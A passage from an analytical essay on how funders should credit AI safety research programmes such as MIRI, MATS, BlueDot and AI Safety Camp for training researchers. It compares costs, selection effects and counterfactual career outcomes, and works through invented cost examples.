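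Two cases, one of them a success, are too few to calculate a rate from. The way Shlegeris chose recipients is more informative. MIRI was paying to train people whose interest it could take for granted, so even a perfect record would show little about recruitment. The project also separated training from research, which the byproduct defence combines. It taught machine learning for a few months, at an average cost of no more than $50,000 per person if only these three used the money, and did not require anyone to spend years on MIRI's own research first.

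### Researchers who could have joined a lab

The charge of inefficiency is strongest for the five people who already had AI research experience. Hubinger is the clearest case. He eventually left MIRI to be closer to the most capable systems, and a job at a lab in 2019 would have put him there sooner, with colleagues who trained large models every day. If Eisenstat had kept working on deep learning instead of joining MIRI in 2017, he might have had almost a decade of practice by 2026 in the skill that interpretability teams most often find that theorists lack.

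One reply is that a lab might have put these people to work on making AI more capable. That risk was real, and although Open Philanthropy preferred the labs, it guessed in 2016 that MIRI mostly did not draw people away from them. Another reply is that the researchers made their own choice and knew their options. Ryan Kidd of MATS similarly argues that his fellows would presumably go elsewhere if they had anything better. But people choose jobs for many reasons. Hubinger chose MIRI largely for convenience, which is a good reason for him, but a donor can infer little from it about where he would have been most useful.

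Barnett came later and had already been through MATS, the kind of programme that critics now recommend. His alternatives were several other safety organisations that were hiring by then.

### What the courses and camps report

BlueDot's 2022 course on AI alignment has the most useful published record, because its organisers looked up everyone they had accepted. They received 450 applications and offered 342 places, at a cost of £440 a student. Judging from the application forms, 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. About two years later, using online searches and a survey, the organisers counted 123 who worked on AI safety more or less full-time.

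Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety, and the organisers claimed only that the course had sped things up for them. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and the organisers believed that most of them would not have entered the field without the course.

If all 20 count as attributable entrants, each cost about £7,500 (342 places at £440, divided by 20), excluding participants' time. "Most" of 20 might mean 12, which would raise the cost to about £12,500. But some of the 85 who said they wanted a safety career would surely have drifted into something else without the course, which would lower it. The organisers were also judging their own course, and an outsider reading the same forms might have been less generous.

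BlueDot's more recent publicity is harder to use as evidence. BlueDot has now trained more than 7,000 people and advertises that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters pointed out that it defines neither the roles nor the group of graduates it counted.

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned Holton and Yagudin of Arb to assess it. Holton and Yagudin disclosed that Arb's directors had attended the camp and had friends in the community, but their method was stricter than BlueDot's. They looked up 101 people from three camps and found 21 who first published on AI after the camp, not counting the camp project. Eight of the 21 had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field, so they had plausibly changed direction. One of the eight, Fabien Roger, went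 on to Redwood Research.

From this, Holton and Yagudin estimated that between 5% and 10% of participants become safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each. The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. It applies the conversion rate of past camps to the organisers' proposed budgets for future ones, and the full range for the cost is $6,000 to $60,000. Of the 24 participants who replied to their survey, four called the camp pivotal. If the camp converted none of the other 225 or so, the rate would fall to 1.6% and the cost would rise to between $37,000 and $187,000.

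ARENA teaches skills to people who have mostly already decided to work on AI safety. In autumn 2024 it chose 33 participants from about 350 applicants. Ten of the participants had worked for more than four years as software engineers at leading companies. They spent four or five weeks in an office shared with several safety organisations. The syllabus covered interpretability, evaluations and reinforcement learning, with an optional week on the basics and a final project. At the end, participants estimated that learning the same content alone from ARENA's materials would have taken them 10.2 weeks.

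ARENA therefore saved its participants roughly five weeks by their own estimate, which is a modest gain. If an experienced programmer can learn the practical basics alone in ten weeks, then a lack of machine-learning experience is a small obstacle for anyone who can afford ten weeks without pay. It would have been a small obstacle for MIRI's engineers too, had the materials existed. The evaluations content took the least time, an estimated 1.6 weeks, but ARENA was teaching it for the first time and concluded that it needed to be harder.

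Four of the 33 had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up when the course ended, and another 24 were applying or planned to. Nobody knows how many of the four would have got those jobs anyway. A reader who looked up the grant put it at £245,895, about £7,500 a participant, and ARENA's staff stressed that they pay no stipends. Two participants became less sure that AI safety was right for them, which ARENA counted as a benefit because it considers the course a fairly cheap way for people to test whether the work suits them. Another reader doubted that five weeks with expenses paid were cheap compared with a hackathon.

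### MATS

Of the direct programmes, MATS is the most like a research job because it gives each fellow an established researcher as a mentor. In its 2024 survey, 72 alumni replied, 46% of those asked, and 78% of them were working on AI alignment. The true share would be about 36% if none of the non-respondents were working on alignment, and about 90% if all of them were. Separately, 78% of the alumni who had published said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Thomas-Walters objected to combining those two answers because "possibly" is noncommittal.

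For 2025, MATS reported that 80% of the alumni who had finished before that year worked on AI safety or security, and that 10% had founded organisations or teams. It also reported that more than 200 were at places such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. In the announcement for its summer 2026 programme, MATS wrote that "about 80% of alumni", out of 446 fellows to date, now work in the field, without limiting the figure to earlier cohorts. MATS didn't explain in either announcement how it counted.

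MATS reported less encouraging early outcomes for its spring 2024 extension. About five months on, it had follow-up information on 18 of the 36 participants. Of these, 61% worked on AI safety full-time, a third were doing independent research, and 17% had found no employment. Most had hoped to join one of the companies that build the most advanced models, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. It attributed this partly to there being more researchers than jobs.

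Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow in 2026 at $40,800. The summer programme's $15,000 stipend and $12,000 computing budget would account for about two-thirds of that. At this price MATS cannot compete with BlueDot as a recruiter, because even if every fellow owed a safety career entirely to MATS, each would cost about four times as much as one of BlueDot's 20. MATS has to be justified by how much better its fellows become or how much sooner they start, and this is how Kidd defends it. He describes its main goal as getting talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, and does not claim that most of them would otherwise have stayed out.

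| Programme | Places | Cost per participant | Reported result | Entrants it may have added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot alignment course, 2022 | 342 from 450 applicants | £440 | 123 in AI safety after two years, up from 18 | Up to 20, or 6% |
| AI Safety Camp, three camps | 101 people traced | $600 to $3,000 | 21 published on AI for the first time | 8, or 8% |
| ARENA, autumn 2024 | 33 from about 350 | About £7,500 | 4 in full-time safety jobs at the end | No estimate |
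| MATS | About 120 from 2,200 in summer 2026 | $40,800 for each extra fellow | About 80% of pre-2025 alumni in AI safety | No estimate |
| MIRI retraining, 2018 | 3 known recipients | At most $50,000 on average | 1 of the 2 who finished in a safety job | No estimate |

The programmes in the table feed into one another, so a donor who added up their reported successes would count some people twice. Chris Clay, an independent researcher, compiled profiles of 647 people who had been through nine fellowships, including MATS, PIBBSS and several in AI governance. Of these, 139 (21%) had done at least one other fellowship. Among the 31 from PIBBSS, the most speculative of the nine, five had done another fellowship first and three did one afterwards. By Clay's rough count, about 30 of the 647 people (4.5%) had gone to the leading AI companies to do work other than safety.

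The costs in the table also leave out the cost of trainees' later work. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* compares several schemes for students with paying for a doctoral student for five years, and its models favour student groups and undergraduate stipends. Such models credit the cheap early programme with years of later work that a university or another donor pays for. Holton and Yagudin made the same point about the camp, whose recruits are cheap only if somebody else pays their salaries.

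### Strong applicants would often have done well anyway

MATS made offers to about one in 18 applicants for summer 2026. Its alumni may have been impressive before they arrived, so their success is no better evidence of teaching than the success of MIRI's alumni.

In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters argued that people that keen are also the most likely to have found another way into alignment research. That is plausible, but someone might equally be willing to work unpaid because every other route was closed to them. It would have been more useful to ask alumni what other offers they had at the time.

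An unsigned set of analyses of MATS's own selection records offers some better evidence, though without a named author it can serve only as a lead. According to MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications*, information available before the programme predicts fairly well who will publish after it. Given one fellow who went on to publish and one who did not, a statistical model picked the right one about three times in four, compared with one in two for a guess. In the later cohorts the best predictor was the applicant's earlier publications. Some of the papers that alumni write after MATS are therefore papers that people like them tend to write. The model's accuracy is probably overstated, because the analyst tested it on the same small groups used to build it.

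Applications predicted mentors' opinions much less well. In the three cohorts that MATS (2026) examined, the whole application explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings of their fellows. A timed coding test helped decide who got in but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. Much of what makes a fellow succeed evidently can't be seen at the start, and good mentoring and luck could be part of it. Screening could also have weakened the predictions, because fellows who all passed it are more alike and so harder to tell apart.

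Asking alumni what helped them has not settled the matter. A 2025 survey of MATS alumni drew 123 responses. The table in the unsigned analysis shows 32 mentions of increased research or technical skill, 30 of a stronger résumé, 24 of professional connections and 21 of a reference from a mentor. The analyst still concluded that connections and credentials dominated and that alumni named skill less often. That follows only if one adds the last three counts together, and the sum may count the same people repeatedly, since respondents could apparently name several things.

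Another table in the same analysis, on what each cohort went on to do, is a further reason for caution. It lists 94% of the latest cohort's respondents at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company, which is possible only if the two categories overlap almost completely. A funder should ask MATS for the original responses before relying on either reading. Which reading is right matters because MIRI's secretive research might have matched MATS on skill but was especially bad at providing a credential.

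### Comparing people who only just got in with people who only just missed

Programmes could separate the effect of training from the effect of selection by following the applicants they narrowly rejected. Suppose a fellowship scores its applicants and takes the top 60. The people ranked around 55th and those ranked around 65th are probably about equally able, so if the first group is much more likely to work on AI safety 18 months later, the fellowship made a difference. If the two groups do equally well, the fellowship mostly picked people who were going to succeed anyway. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and researchers have used it to study early-career science grants and business start-up schemes.

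None of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters audited had published such a comparison, or one with any other comparison group. Only two had reported the response rate for the survey behind their results. All 17 score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so they already have records of the people the study needs. Most of the outcomes are public, since anyone can look up where a person works. Thomas-Walters advised programmes to get applicants' consent before using their scores this way, and to publish their definitions of success before looking at the data.

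Such a comparison would measure the effect only on people near the cut-off. But an organiser of ML4Good, which runs short training camps, commented that the camps exist mainly for the best three participants in each group. Replying to another commenter with a similar worry about exceptional people, Thomas-Walters argued that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Her argument is sound, but a programme could still make a huge difference to one exceptional person, and a study of borderline applicants would not measure that effect.

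Some rejected applicants also become fellows the next year, and others go to a rival programme. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers* shows that 26% of summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and that mentors ranked 15% of returning applicants, compared with 6% of newcomers. The comparison would then measure what MATS adds to the other routes into the field, which is arguably what a donor wants to know.

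The largest problem is probably the small sample. MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026. Comparing them with the 63 lowest-ranked fellows would usually miss any difference smaller than about 20 percentage points (for example, 80% of fellows working in AI safety against 60% of those on the waiting list). Several programmes would have to pool their records to detect a smaller difference. MATS mentors also make the final choice, each with their own ranking, so that stage has no single cut-off to study.

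Even a clear difference would not prove that the fellows had learned anything. Employers may treat admission to a competitive fellowship as a sign of quality and hire the person ranked 55th because of it. The fellowship would have helped her career, and perhaps saved the employer some searching, without changing what she could do.

Kidd resisted going further by choosing some fellows by lottery. He argued that AI is advancing too fast to give up places to weaker candidates, that mentors volunteer their time and insist on choosing whom they work with, and that the results would take six to 18 months to appear. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but, as Thomas-Walters pointed out, they don't apply to a study of past applicants. He also mentioned that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results, and that MATS was preparing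 a new analysis. ML4Good has said it will try to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

MIRI is unusually well placed to compare the people it trained with similar people it didn't. It rejected at least 140 applicants for its 2018 summer fellowship, and they have since had eight years to build careers. If MIRI kept its rankings, a researcher could find out in a few weeks whether those who just missed a place now work on AI safety as often as those who got one. That would be better evidence about MIRI's early courses than testimony from people who attended them. The comparison wouldn't cover MIRI's staff, because it hired too few people, and mostly ones it already knew.

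### The alternatives in 2026

People who want to work on AI safety today have many more choices. MATS moved to three fellowships a year in 2026, and its autumn round, which began in late September, has new tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations. Its summer programme also had a theory track, so a logician no longer needs an institute like MIRI to find a mentor interested in abstract work. The charge that speculative programmes train people inefficiently therefore applies to nearly everyone a new one might hire. The exceptions are people whom the existing fellowships would reject or never reach, and a programme that claims to serve them should be able to name some.

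The growth in direct training has also made each newly trained junior researcher less valuable to the field. Weronika Żurek, whose review of the job market Thomas-Walters cites, estimates that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. She thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and good grantmakers. When many good candidates compete for one job, a programme that places its graduate there may only have displaced someone just as good. None of the 17 programmes has published anything on such displacement. Thomas-Walters suggested asking employers, when they hire someone, who else was on the final list and what they would have done without the person they chose.

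The shortage of mentors is perhaps the best argument that defenders of speculative research have today. Kidd considers strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows. A ten-week course cannot produce a strong mentor, but several years on the staff of a research institute might. Lisa Thiergart was already supervising MATS fellows while she worked at MIRI, though she had trained at MATS herself. A fellow who wants to learn interpretability also needs a mentor who has practised it. Defenders of a particular programme can check the argument by counting how many mentors on the fellowships' published lists used to work there and noting what they now teach.

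## How much credit to give a programme for training

A speculative programme may train people well and still be an expensive way to get trained people. To find out whether it is, a funder has to put recruitment, teaching and lost time into the same unit. The most convenient unit is a year of useful work by an ordinary AI safety researcher. In that unit, training credit is a sum over everyone who passed through the programme:

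T = Σᵢ (Aᵢ + gᵢBᵢ − Lᵢ)

T is the training credit, and Σᵢ means adding up the bracket for each person i, including people who left the field. Aᵢ is the number of years of safety work they do after the programme that they would not have done without it. Bᵢ is the number of later years of safety work they would have done anyway, and gᵢ is the fraction by which the programme improved those years, so 0.1 means 10% more useful. Lᵢ is the useful safety work, in years, that they would have done elsewhere while the programme employed them.

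A programme that brings someone into the field two years early adds two years to A. If it puts someone off AI safety for good, A is negative. L is easy to forget because nobody sees work that did not happen. In 2016 Open Philanthropy guessed that MIRI mostly didn't draw people away from better places, which amounts to setting L near zero. That was reasonable for a logician whom no other safety team would have hired, but not for Evan Hubinger, who was already in the field. The sum leaves out the research people do during the programme because a funder should value it separately.

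Suppose an engineer spends four years in a speculative programme and the next ten in evaluations. There was a 60% chance that she would have entered the field anyway, two years after she joined the programme. A is then 4 years (40% of ten), B is 6 (60% of ten), and L is 1.2 (60% of the two-year delay). If the programme made her 10% better at the work, which adds 10% of B, the credit is 4 + 0.6 − 1.2, or 3.4 years, compared with the ten that a defender would claim by crediting the programme with her whole career in evaluations.

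### A worked example

Suppose a programme employs ten researchers for four years at $300,000 each per year in salary and overhead, for a total of $12 million. Five of them later move to other safety work, and each had a 60% chance of entering the field anyway. Five times 40% is two, so the programme has produced two attributable entrants, people who would not have worked on AI safety without it, at $6 million each. These inputs are invented, except the $300,000, which has some basis in MIRI's record.

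According to a review by Open Philanthropy, $1.5 million a year would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers in 2016, which implies $250,000 to $375,000 each. Other figures in the review imply somewhat less, since a budget of $3 million to $4 million would have paid for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers and the staff who ran the institute, or about $180,000 to $310,000 per researcher. Five movers out of ten is generous compared with MIRI, where only six of 19 research staff are confirmed movers.

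A direct training programme is far cheaper. MATS's cost of $40,800 for each extra fellow is consistent with what it now offers. According to MATS, its ten-week autumn 2026 fellowship provides $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing. That comes to about $30,000 per fellow before housing, meals and travel. If I guess that one fellow in ten would otherwise have stayed out of AI safety, MATS spends about $400,000 for each person it brings into the field, and each entrant from the speculative programme would have to be 15 times as valuable for the two programmes to be equally cost-effective.

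AI Safety Camp looks cheaper still, at up to $30,000 per new researcher on its assessors' main estimate, but that excludes the training its recruits need afterwards. Arb Research put a year of upskilling in AI safety at about $53,000, based on grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity fund that supported many people at this stage. Adding that year raises the cost to $83,000 and the break-even multiple to about 72. Many people leaving a speculative programme also need such a year because they have had little practice in machine learning.

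Speculative programmes also take longer to produce useful researchers. Suppose a funder thinks research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, perhaps because she expects very capable AI soon. Ten years of work starting today are worth about 4.5 years of present work, and ten years starting four years from now are worth about 1.8. The four-year wait alone would raise the break-even multiple from 15 to about 37. The wait is often much shorter for direct programmes. According to one reply to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026), in many cases people did useful work within a year of getting involved, even among university students.

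The table changes the inputs of the example and leaves the wait out. It keeps the cost of a direct entrant at $400,000.

| Change to the example | Attributable entrants | Cost of each | Break-even multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | $6 million | 15 |
| Only three people move | 1.2 | $10 million | 25 |
| 20% chance of entering anyway | 4 | $3 million | 7.5 |
| 90% chance of entering anyway | 0.5 | $24 million | 60 |
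| Researchers stay two years | 2 | $3 million | 7.5 |
| $200,000 per researcher-year | 2 | $4 million | 10 |
| Seven move, 20% chance, two years, $200,000 | 5.6 | $0.7 million | 1.8 |
| Three move, 90% chance, four years, $375,000 | 0.3 | $50 million | 125 |

The result depends most on the chance that people would have entered anyway, which nobody has measured for any speculative programme. Even with every input in the speculative programme's favour, its entrants would have to be nearly twice as valuable as those from a direct programme. That row is too optimistic, since researchers who stay two years probably learn less than those who stay four. The weakest estimate on the other side is that one in ten MATS fellows is an attributable entrant. If only one in 50 is, each costs about $2 million, and the multiple in the original example falls from 15 to three.

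Counting only entrants also leaves out teaching and lost time. If each of the five movers resembles the engineer above, together they are worth 17 researcher-years. If one of the five would otherwise have spent the four years at another safety organisation, the total drops to 13. Counting only the two entrants, at ten years each, gives 20, which is too much credit for this programme.

### Crediting the research as well

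The comparison so far has charged the whole $12 million budget to researcher training, though few funders would pay that much for training alone. It is fairer to value the training at what it would cost elsewhere. At $400,000 each, training two entrants is worth $800,000, or about 7% of the budget, so the research has to justify the other 93%. For a funder who already likes the research, the training amounts to a small discount. In the most favourable row of the table, training covers about 56% of a much smaller budget, so the research has to justify much less.

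A defender could reply that research is overvalued relative to training. Asya Bergal, who wrote the case for capacity-building work, split her time in 2021 between grants for technical research and grants for bringing people into the field. She came to think that the grants for bringing people in did several times as much good, perhaps ten times, though the technical opportunities have since improved. Arb Research concluded more cautiously that paying for new researchers through the camp was slightly better than paying for a typical safety project, and warned that this depended heavily on one's views about AI safety. But Bergal and Arb were judging programmes that exist to bring people in. If people matter more than research, a funder has more reason to support the programmes that train them most cheaply.

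### Rival research programmes

A funder choosing between MIRI and another research group should remember that the other group trains its staff too. Suppose an empirical safety lab also employs ten people for four years. Eight later do safety work elsewhere, but each had an 80% chance of entering the field anyway, because machine-learning researchers have more ways into it. If each does ten years of later work, and the lab improved the work they would have done anyway by 10%, the lab gets credit for 16 years for recruitment and 6.4 for teaching, or 22.4 in total. The speculative programme in the worked example gets 20 and 3, or 23 in total. Both totals leave out lost time.

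The speculative programme's advantage in training is therefore about half a researcher-year, although its defenders could truthfully claim credit for 23. If the empirical lab supervises better and improves its people by 20%, the lab comes out almost six researcher-years ahead. These inputs are also invented, but the two differences they describe are likely to be real. A programme of logicians recruits people whom others miss, and an empirical lab gives its staff practice they will use in their next job.

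Research groups also train people through short courses. In the 2023 survey of career influences that Bergal's team ran, nine of the 329 respondents named Redwood Research, and seven of them were counted under its machine-learning and interpretability courses.

Bergal also asked several people how they had come to work on AI risk. Adam Kaufman did MATS with Redwood as his host and thought he had needed to intern there to get a full-time job. Gabriel Wu took one of Redwood's courses, later worked with the Alignment Research Center and then joined OpenAI's alignment staff. He said that Harvard's student AI safety group and a visit to Constellation, a shared office for safety organisations in Berkeley, had mattered most. Bergal chose these people because she thought their work was valuable, so their accounts can't show how often such careers happen. But they suggest that a programme's defender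 should ask alumni what mattered to them before crediting their longest job.

Shlegeris told Bergal that MATS and Redwood represented two philosophies of how to get more safety research done. He found it very unclear which was better, and considered MATS at the very least competitive. Although he has spent years building a research group, he evidently doesn't think the group is easily better than MATS, even when its research counts in full.

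### A few founders may hold most of the value

An average over movers treats someone who joins an evaluations team and someone who founds one as equally valuable. Ryan Kidd argued against this in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) because founders recruit, train and employ many others. By his figures, the number of researchers MATS deploys was growing by 25% a year, while applications from mentors grew by 50% and those from would-be fellows even faster. At 25% a year the field would grow about sixfold in eight years, and Kidd wants it to grow at least tenfold. He acknowledged that he had a conflict of interest, as a founder himself, and less evidence than he would have liked.

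If he is right, a single founder could rescue a speculative programme's record. MIRI's best candidate is Shlegeris, and Andrew Critch, last reported at the start-up Encultured AI, might be another. Two out of 19 is about one in ten, roughly the share of MATS alumni who have founded organisations. If a founder is worth 100 ordinary entrants and one entrant in ten becomes a founder, the average entrant from either MIRI or MATS is worth 10.9 ordinary ones, and the break-even multiple stays at 15. A speculative programme would have to produce founders at a much higher rate than direct programmes do to change the result.

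People who choose to work on something that nobody else believes in may be more willing to start organisations, but a sample of 19 people is too small to show this. An average would also hide how unevenly the value is distributed. If each programme had two entrants attributable to it, and each entrant had a one-in-ten chance of becoming a founder, 81% of programmes would produce no founder. A funder should therefore calculate the credit both with and without the most successful person. In MIRI's case, the difference depends largely on what Shlegeris would have done otherwise. His earlier month on trial at OpenAI suggests that he might well have entered the field by another route.

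Several programmes can claim credit for the same founder. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, told Bergal that it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". He also credited the personal grants that let him take up safety work, the funders who provided Apollo's starting capital, and people who encouraged him, including his MATS mentor, Hubinger. Hubinger moved from MIRI to Anthropic at around that time, so MIRI could, at a stretch, claim part of the credit too. Each claim may be correct, because Apollo might not exist if any one of these had been missing. A funder who added the claims together would count Apollo several times.

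Kidd's career is a better test of the founders argument, because he did speculative research under John Wentworth, a theorist who works on the foundations of agency, before running MATS. He ranked that research phase last of the seven influences he listed for Bergal. He still called the time to think and read crucial to expanding MATS, so the phase deserves some credit, but it lasted months and cost much less than a research post.

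Founders can also do great harm. One commenter on Kidd's post objected that the central examples of founders in AI safety are the people who started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind, companies that many people in the field blame for speeding up AI. Kidd's own examples included Redwood, METR and MIRI. He knew of two start-ups from the field that sell training data or environments to AI developers, compared with roughly 150 organisations that promote safety. If a few founders are each worth 100 ordinary researchers, a few others may each be worth minus 100, and an average over so few people could be positive or negative.

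### Whether moving to another field is a gain

These calculations all value a year of interpretability work the same as a year of any other safety work. Many funders would accept this. The best argument for it is that very capable AI now looks likely to come from deep learning, the case in which Open Philanthropy's advisers had expected least from agent foundations. A researcher who moves to interpretability can test her ideas on the kind of system people are worried about. If her old programme gave her a reason to care and a clear idea of what could go wrong, the funder finally benefits from its grant when she moves.

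The strongest case against counting such a move as a gain is Wentworth's argument in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that the field selects people who work on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. He imagined two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice studies how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors its overseers rely on. After a few months she understands why this is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge their claims. He produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, although they can't easily tell whether his work helps anyone survive.

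On this view, the movers' success in their new jobs is weak evidence that the moves were good, since the same selection would produce successful movers even if the work were useless. Wentworth assumed that most safety research is of Bob's kind, without trying to prove it there, and conceded that under his model the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones. His example also limits the objection, because Alice had made no headway on the hard problem and her departure does not set it back. The loss is serious only when someone with a record of results, like Scott Garrabrant, gives up the work. A funder who agrees with Wentworth should pay such people to stay and be suspicious of a programme that advertises how many have left.

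Wentworth's view is also a problem for the training claim. After trying to train people for the hard problems, he concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study, to roughly the level of a postdoctoral physicist. If he is right, programmes for such work should select people who already have that background, and they can take less credit for what those people can do.

Other critics worry that safety training supplies AI companies with staff. MATS listed three alumni of its earlier cohorts who said they worked on AI capabilities, meaning on making AI more powerful. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and one of those two also worked on alignment. In a larger count, Chris Clay found about 30 of 647 fellowship participants doing work other than safety at the leading companies. If 80% of the 647 work on safety, each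 of the 30 would have to do about 17 times as much harm as a safety researcher does good to cancel out the benefit. That seems unlikely, because the companies employ so many other people that one more makes little difference.

The more serious worry is about the safety researchers themselves. A tool that shows how a network works may also show an engineer how to make it more efficient. A commenter on Kidd's post went further, claiming that working at the leading companies had pressured many safety researchers into badly understating the risks. Kidd replied that Anthropic's safety work has some value and that he would like more people to do it. If the commenter is right, a move from MIRI to Anthropic may do harm, however good the researcher's training was.

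We can include these disagreements in the calculation by weighting each year of later work by field. Suppose three of the five movers go to interpretability at AI companies, one to evaluations and one to governance. Each adds four years of work that would not otherwise have happened, for a total of 20. The weights in the table are illustrations of each view, and nobody mentioned above has proposed them.

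| View of the moves | Interpretability, 12 years | Evaluations, 4 years | Governance, 4 years | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them are gains | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Most of them leave the harder problem | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 5.6 |
| Work inside AI companies does harm | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The same alumni careers count for 20 years of credit, about six, or none, depending on which of the three views a funder takes. Better tracing of alumni would not settle this, because the views differ about which work reduces the risk. A funder should choose how much weight to give each field before looking at where the alumni went. Otherwise she will be tempted to give the most weight to whichever field took the most of them.

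### Which grant decisions training credit can change

Training credit can settle the choice between two research programmes that look about equally promising, since even a 7% discount breaks a tie. A funder who values what people do after they leave can also ask a programme to let junior staff publish, give them some practice with current AI systems and offer shorter terms. In the worked example, halving the length of stay halves the cost of each entrant, as long as people still learn enough to move.

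Credit for training matters most when a programme is closing. The funder cannot recover the money already spent, and the researchers may be about to leave AI safety. In the worked example, five of the ten researchers do not move. Offering each of them $50,000 to retrain, the upper estimate for MIRI's 2018 retraining project, would cost $250,000. If just one of them then took up safety work instead of leaving, the total would still be less than the $400,000 cost of a direct entrant. Nobody seems to have made such an offer to the agent-foundations team as a whole when MIRI closed it in 2024, though several members wanted above all to continue their research.

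The credit a programme gets for training can also determine which budget should fund it. Coefficient Giving has a capacity-building team of 11, about a third of its AI grantmaking staff, separate from the people who fund technical research. A programme that mainly claims to train researchers belongs with that team, which can compare it with MATS and BlueDot. The technical grantmakers don't have that comparison, and would be judging the programme on research that even its defenders no longer present as its main benefit.

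Training credit cannot justify funding a programme whose research the funder thinks is worthless, unless nearly every uncertain input favours the programme. It also cannot help the case for research that involves no posts. In 2016 MIRI told Open Philanthropy that it would put any money beyond its target budget into prizes for open technical questions in AI safety, and that it would like to offer $5 million in prizes. A prize might attract someone new to the subject, but it would not pay anyone to learn for four years, so a funder would have to judge the prizes almost entirely by the value of the answers.
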